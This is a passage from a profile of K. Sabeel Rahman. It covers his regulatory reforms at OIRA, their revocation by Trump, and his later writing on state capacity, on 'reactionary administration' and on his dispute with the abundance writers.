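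Early consultation takes time, though, which makes it hard to combine with two-week reviews. Rahman suggests that agencies consult people while planning their work, so that less remains to be done when a rule is urgent. This could work for problems an agency can foresee, but less well for a pandemic. In late 2024 he acknowledged that agencies hadn't yet widely adopted this kind of participation.

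### Data and paperwork

OIRA also approves most of the forms that people fill in for the federal government. In an April 2022 memo, it told agencies to count and reduce the full burden of applying for benefits, including the time, money and stress. A parent may lose a day's pay to bring documents to an office, even if the form takes ten minutes. Rahman presented the policy in a blog post, where he complained of "long forms, long lines, and lots of documents", ExecutiveGov reported. His name isn't on the memo itself, Young and Mancini's *Improving Access to Public Benefits Programs Through the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2022).

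American Action Forum's *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2022) put the total burden of federal paperwork at about 10.5 billion hours and called the memo "a limited policy action". The think tank had a point, since many of the requirements come from laws that OIRA can't change. A review of the Open Government Partnership commitment *Prioritize Administrative Burden Reductions through the Paperwork Reduction Act* also rated its ambition as low. OIRA issued more detailed advice in December 2022, while Rahman was in charge, and later published yearly reports on what agencies had changed, according to its *Burden Reduction Initiative*. Rahman expected the work to take years.

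The administration also worked on the government's data. In April 2022 a working group set up under the equity order called for statistics broken down by group, because a national average can hide a programme's failure to reach particular people. In January 2023 the budget office, of which OIRA is part, proposed new standards for data on race and ethnicity. The final version came out in 2024, after Rahman had left. It merged two questions into one and added a Middle Eastern or North African category, according to Digital Government Hub's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)*.

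Patrice commented on the November invitation that nobody had paid attention to the "Information" in OIRA's name for years. The paperwork and data projects suggest this was too harsh, but in his essays Rahman wrote far more about regulation than about the rest of OIRA's information work, such as privacy.

### The delay and its critics

Biden took 600 days to nominate an OIRA administrator. The previous four presidents took between 67 and 118 days to name their first nominees, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Timeline for OIRA Nominees in New Administrations*. The delay frustrated progressives because the Democrats' tiny majority in Congress made executive action more important. Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University called it "astonishing". When Biden chose Revesz, a longtime defender of cost-benefit analysis, many saw it as a win for the party establishment, according to E&E News'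 *White House announces regulations, DOE nominees*.

The vacancy, for which Rahman wasn't responsible, gave him the chance to run the office but probably slowed the reforms. Observers told Brugger in August 2022 that Mancini, as a civil servant, couldn't deal with agency heads as an equal. Rahman's promotion nine days later gave OIRA a political leader again, though still not one the Senate had confirmed.

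Conservatives objected to the direction of the reforms. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *332 Costliest Rules in the Fall 2022 Unified Agenda of Federal Regulations* (2023) accused Biden of turning the budget office from a watchdog over regulation into a promoter of it. Rahman would accept part of that description, since he wanted OIRA to help agencies act faster, but he also defended its role in testing their evidence.

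Rahman replied to critics in *Building the Administrative State We Need*, a June 2023 post that closed a debate on the Yale journal's Notice & Comment blog. Some contributors thought the reforms went too far, and others thought they would change little. He said both groups were focusing too narrowly on OIRA, and pointed to the administration's wider work on industrial policy, benefits and equity. This reply answers the charge that the administration was timid better than it answers the economists, who doubted particular methods.

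### What Trump revoked

A 2023 Brookings Institution article by Xavier de Souza Briggs and Jessika Sherman, which Rahman cited in *Rewiring Regulation*, described the administration's equity programme as an attempt to change how officials worked as well as what their instructions said. Working habits can outlast an executive order, and many of the reforms were small additions to a system that both parties had long used. But Rahman also warned that continuity "is a challenge". His brief came out on 1 November 2024, four days before Trump won the election.

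Trump revoked Executive Order 14094 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which returned the threshold to $100 million. He revoked Biden's main equity orders the same day. On 31 January he told the budget office to withdraw the new Circular A-4 and restore the 2003 version. The new circular had applied to most final rules only since 1 January, so agencies had very little time to apply it to them. In August 2025 he also revoked Biden's order on competition, which had asked agencies to pay more attention to market power.

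Biden had made these changes without Congress, so Trump could undo them the same way. In his June 2023 post, Rahman had suggested that Congress write some of the principles into law and give agencies steadier funding. The work on benefit forms has a firmer basis, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires OIRA to review the forms under any president. But each administration still has a good deal of choice about how hard to press agencies to simplify them.

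## What has he done since leaving government?

Rahman went back to university teaching and began writing about how to build federal agencies that work better and give the public more say. He started before the 2024 election, and Trump's second term has made the subject more urgent.

He left OIRA in early 2023 and had joined Cornell Law School by June 2024, when the Roosevelt Institute described him as a professor there. Sources differ on whether he is an associate or full professor, though he is simply "professor of law" in his recent biographies. He teaches constitutional and administrative law to first-year and more advanced students. The Roosevelt Institute, which has published several of his policy papers, lists him as a member of its board and faculty co-chair of the LPE Project. He is also on the board of the Association for Law and Political Economy, according to his Just Security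 biography.

### What makes a government capable

In *Building the Government We Need*, Rahman (2024) set out his view of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its policies. A capable government can work out what to do about a problem and then do it without interest groups diverting the benefits. It may still fail, because even a well-run policy can turn out to be wrong.

Capacity also varies by task. During the pandemic, the federal government helped companies develop vaccines quickly but struggled to get relief money to people who had lost their jobs. So Rahman thinks it makes little sense to ask whether the American state is strong or weak overall.

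One of his simpler explanations is that agencies need money, staff and information. He says that the federal government often has only a few specialists on a complex subject, so hiring one more may be the fastest way to improve the work. He cites a 2023 study of highway contracts by Zachary Liscow and two colleagues, who found that investing in administrative staff brought in more bidders and saved money.

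How an agency organises its staff matters too. Before the 2008 crisis, several financial regulators had some duty to protect consumers, but many neglected it. Congress then moved those duties to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so complaints about predatory loans went to people whose main job was to deal with them.

Other causes lie outside the agencies. Officials who expect a hostile judge or an attack from Congress add another study to protect themselves, which delays the rule. On this account, a lot of red tape results from who has power over the agencies.

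Rahman also borrows a conjecture from the sociologist Charles Tilly that capacity and inclusion support each other, and that a state with plenty of one and little of the other eventually loses people's trust. China is hard to square with this conjecture, since it has built railways and power stations very quickly without much democratic inclusion. The conjecture may still be right, but the loss of trust could take a long time.

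### More power and less

In *The Next Progressive State*, Rahman uses these ideas to explain what was wrong before 2025. Courts are supposed to check that every agency has followed the law and given reasons. He argues that these checks are strictest for agencies that protect workers or pay benefits, and loosest for immigration enforcement, surveillance and prisons.

In 2021 the Department of Labor used an emergency power to require larger employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for Covid-19, a rule that affected 84 million workers. Even this emergency process took several months, partly because OIRA had to review the rule within the executive branch. The Supreme Court then blocked the rule. Rahman blames the Court more than the delay. The majority's stated reason was that Congress had let the department regulate the dangers of work, and Covid-19 was a danger everywhere. If that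 is the obstacle, Congress could remove it by writing a clearer law, which is one of the changes Rahman wants.

His other main example is disability benefits, which can take months or years to obtain. Agencies have too few staff and old computer systems, and applicants may need documents from doctors and managers. Rahman thinks the larger cause is political. In his view, opponents of these programmes, often appealing to racial prejudice, used the fear of fraud to justify requirements that keep people out. He saw that things could be different during the pandemic, when Congress expanded the child tax credit in 2021, nearly halving child poverty. Congress then let the expansion lapse.

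Rahman wants agencies to have more power to protect people from companies and provide benefits, but less power to watch, detain or punish people. He would enrol people automatically in programmes they qualify for, and have workers help inspectors find dangers in their own workplaces. He would also restore due process in immigration enforcement and dismantle the databases that the Trump administration has built from Americans' private records.

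Automatic enrolment and dismantling databases are hard to combine. To enrol a family in food aid without an application, the government has to know its size and income, and one agency will usually have to get that information from another. Rahman says this must not become surveillance. But a system that can be used to find everyone who qualifies for food aid can also be used to find people for other reasons, so whether it becomes surveillance depends largely on who may use it and for what. He is co-editing a series of reform proposals for the online law and policy journal Just Security, and one of them, by Hannah Bloch-Wehba, addresses this problem by rethinking the Privacy Act.

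He also thinks White House staff should have less power over agencies, especially where Congress has given an agency a clear duty. This is a striking position for someone who ran OIRA. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Reconstruct the Bureaucracy, Don't Just Rebuild It* (2026), he contrasted OIRA with the kind of central body he would like, which would help agencies do more instead of adding another check. One possibility is a National Investment Authority to coordinate public investment in clean energy. He wants Congress to consider adding seats to the Supreme Court and narrowing the cases it can hear, though a later Congress with different views could do the same.

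AI comes up only briefly in this work. In 2024 Rahman wrote that agencies need the expertise and data to find out whether companies' AI systems charge consumers more or deny insurance to particular communities. In 2025 he called for many more technologists in government and suggested a guaranteed income that would support workers facing job losses from AI, among others. In an August 2026 essay, he and Sam Berger, who followed him at OIRA, mention disruption from AI as one of the problems the next administration will inherit.

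### His account of the second Trump administration

In *Anti-Domination and the Future of Progressive Administration*, an essay for the LPE blog, Rahman calls Trump's way of governing "reactionary administration" and divides it into three projects. The Trump administration is dismantling some agencies by firing their staff and dropping their rules, such as a proposed limit on companies that sell personal data. It is weaponising others, above all Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and using federal grants to force universities and other institutions to submit. It is also personalising power by testing new staff for loyalty and bringing more decisions under the president's direct control.

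He thinks all three serve to restore inequalities of race, sex and class that earlier reforms had reduced. Unlike "deregulation", this explains why the same administration guts the agencies that protect workers and pours money into ICE.

In *Anti-Domination and Administration*, Rahman (2025) connects this to citizenship. Workers may have a legal right to a safe workplace, but the right means little if the government has fired the inspectors. He argues that people in that position are not equal citizens in practice. Cutting an agency's staff is therefore a way to take rights away without repealing any law.

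One of his favourite historical examples blurs the line between good and bad uses of power. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by anyone who received federal money. As Rahman tells it in Equitable Growth's *In conversation with Sabeel Rahman*, activists then pressed the federal health department to apply the ban to segregated hospitals, and the department created a civil rights office that checked whether hospitals were desegregating their wards. Today the Department of Education is also using federal money as leverage, to pressure universities over their diversity policies.

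Rahman would say that the hospital campaign reduced domination and the university campaign increases it. That won't persuade anyone who sees diversity programmes as discrimination. His argument about procedure is stronger. He accuses the administration of substituting the president's wishes for the law and evidence that agencies need to justify their decisions.

The administration defends presidential control of agencies on democratic grounds, since the Constitution gives executive power to an elected president and agency officials are unelected. In a February 2025 executive order on independent agencies, it argued that officials with so much power are accountable to the public only if the president supervises them. Nicholas Lemann, who runs Columbia Global Reports, describes a broader conservative complaint in his letter introducing Rahman's new book, that an army of liberal bureaucrats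 follows its own preferences instead of the public's needs.

Rahman replies that winning an election doesn't entitle a president to act arbitrarily, and that a democratic government has to give good reasons for what it does. Still, the conservative argument has some force against him in particular, because he complained in his dissertation about officials who answer to no one, and letting the president fire them is the simplest way to make them answer to someone. He would rather have them answer to Congress and to the people their decisions affect. But he calls Congress "sclerotic, unresponsive, and unrepresentative", so his alternative also depends on repairing Congress.

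### The dispute with the abundance writers

The "abundance" writers, the best known of whom is the journalist Ezra Klein, want government to build housing and clean energy much faster. They think the state is "choking on its own procedures", as FAS's *Bureaucracy as Social Hope* puts it. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at Michigan, calls this the "procedure fetish". Conservatives added requirements because they distrusted government, and liberals added more because they feared that companies would capture it.

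Rahman agrees that agencies are too slow and that excess procedure is one reason. But he told Equitable Growth that removing it is "at best a relatively small part" of the work. He puts more weight on the lack of money, staff and up-to-date legal authority. He says neither party in Congress gave agencies the resources to modernise, although agencies have to regulate companies with far more to spend.

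*State Capacity for Building Infrastructure* (Liscow 2024) supports the point about staff. It lists three weaknesses behind the slow pace and high cost of American infrastructure projects, starting with personnel. Public pay has fallen behind private pay, the workforce hasn't kept up with the workload, and governments have turned to contractors, which raises costs. However, Liscow also co-wrote the highway study that Rahman cites, so the two findings are not independent.

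Bagley has a good answer to the suggestion that abundance writers neglect power. He argues that procedures meant to prevent capture can make it worse. A large company can pay lawyers to comment on every draft and sue over every omission, while a tenants' group usually can't. Cutting procedure would take that advantage away from the company. Giving the agency more money might not, because an agency with twice the staff could write longer studies for the same judges. Rahman can reply that judges will still review an agency's decisions after it has simplified its own process.

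The two sides also differ about motives. The Niskanen Center's *The How We Need Now*, a guide by reformers who share many of the abundance writers' concerns, assumes that most elected leaders in both parties want agencies to be able to do their jobs. Rahman thinks opponents often weaken agencies on purpose. Better hiring and simpler rules could win support from both parties if the Niskanen Center is right, but if Rahman is right, opponents will undo them when they get the chance.

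His view fits benefits well, and he points out that the Republican budget law of 2025 added paperwork requirements for food aid. It fits housing in California less well, because Democrats have governed the state for years and it still builds slowly. Abundance writers take many of their examples from places like that.

By 2026 Rahman had moved closer to the abundance writers on speed. In Just Security's *Building Governing Machinery for the Next Pro-Democracy Moment*, he and Berger complained that many regulations couldn't take full effect within a single presidential term. They want officials to take more risks, correct mistakes quickly, and make more use of enforcement, licences, grants and contracts where a new regulation would take too long. In his Roosevelt Institute essay on climate policy, Rahman proposed giving unions, employers and local communities a real say in early planning in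 return for fewer chances to block a project later. Many of those writers could accept that trade, though people who missed the early planning might not.

Faster government is also more dangerous in the wrong hands. To reduce that risk, Rahman and Berger would limit coercive powers, such as surveillance and immigration enforcement, while expanding the powers that serve the public. Grants don't fit clearly into either group. They would use grants more, but Rahman has also condemned Trump for using them as a weapon, and a future president could use any shortcuts Rahman and Berger create.

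### The blueprints and the new books

The August essay opened *Reinvention Blueprints* (2026), a series that Rahman and Berger are co-editing with Just Security. The early papers deal with government staffing and organisation, which Rahman thinks the abundance writers underrate. According to NOTUS's *Ex-Biden Officials Are Planning How to Build Back the Government Post-DOGE*, two contributors from New America proposed a cabinet-level Department of Services to handle personnel, technology and financial management across government. Another paper called for changes to federal pay and hiring. A single department might do this work better than dozens of separate offices, but it would also give a hostile president one place from which to disable all three functions. Rahman told NOTUS that the aim should go beyond "gluing the broken pieces of the vase back together".

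His new book, *Remaking the State*, came out on 10 November 2026, and Talking Points Memo ran an article by him the same day. The book returns to the subject of his first. According to the publisher's description, the next administrative state should focus on countering domination, by protecting people from exclusion and exploitation and by making government itself more accountable. A Swedish bookseller lists the book as *In Praise of Bureaucracy*, probably an earlier title. The new title suits the argument better, because Rahman criticises the old bureaucracy almost as much as he defends it. Lemann calls him "no apologist", but he is the book's publisher and so not a neutral judge.

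Rahman's next book, *The Next Reconstruction*, is forthcoming from The New Press. Its title recalls *The Case for a Third Reconstruction* (2025), his essay in *Dissent* magazine arguing that Trump's opponents couldn't simply restore the old institutions. The first Reconstruction followed the Civil War, and historians often call the civil rights era the second. He argues that the country needed new institutions as well as new rights in both periods. He discussed Reconstruction, the New Deal and the Constitution on *K. Sabeel Rahman on the Case for a Third Reconstruction*, a podcast the Democratic Constitution Blog (2026) released on 20 November.
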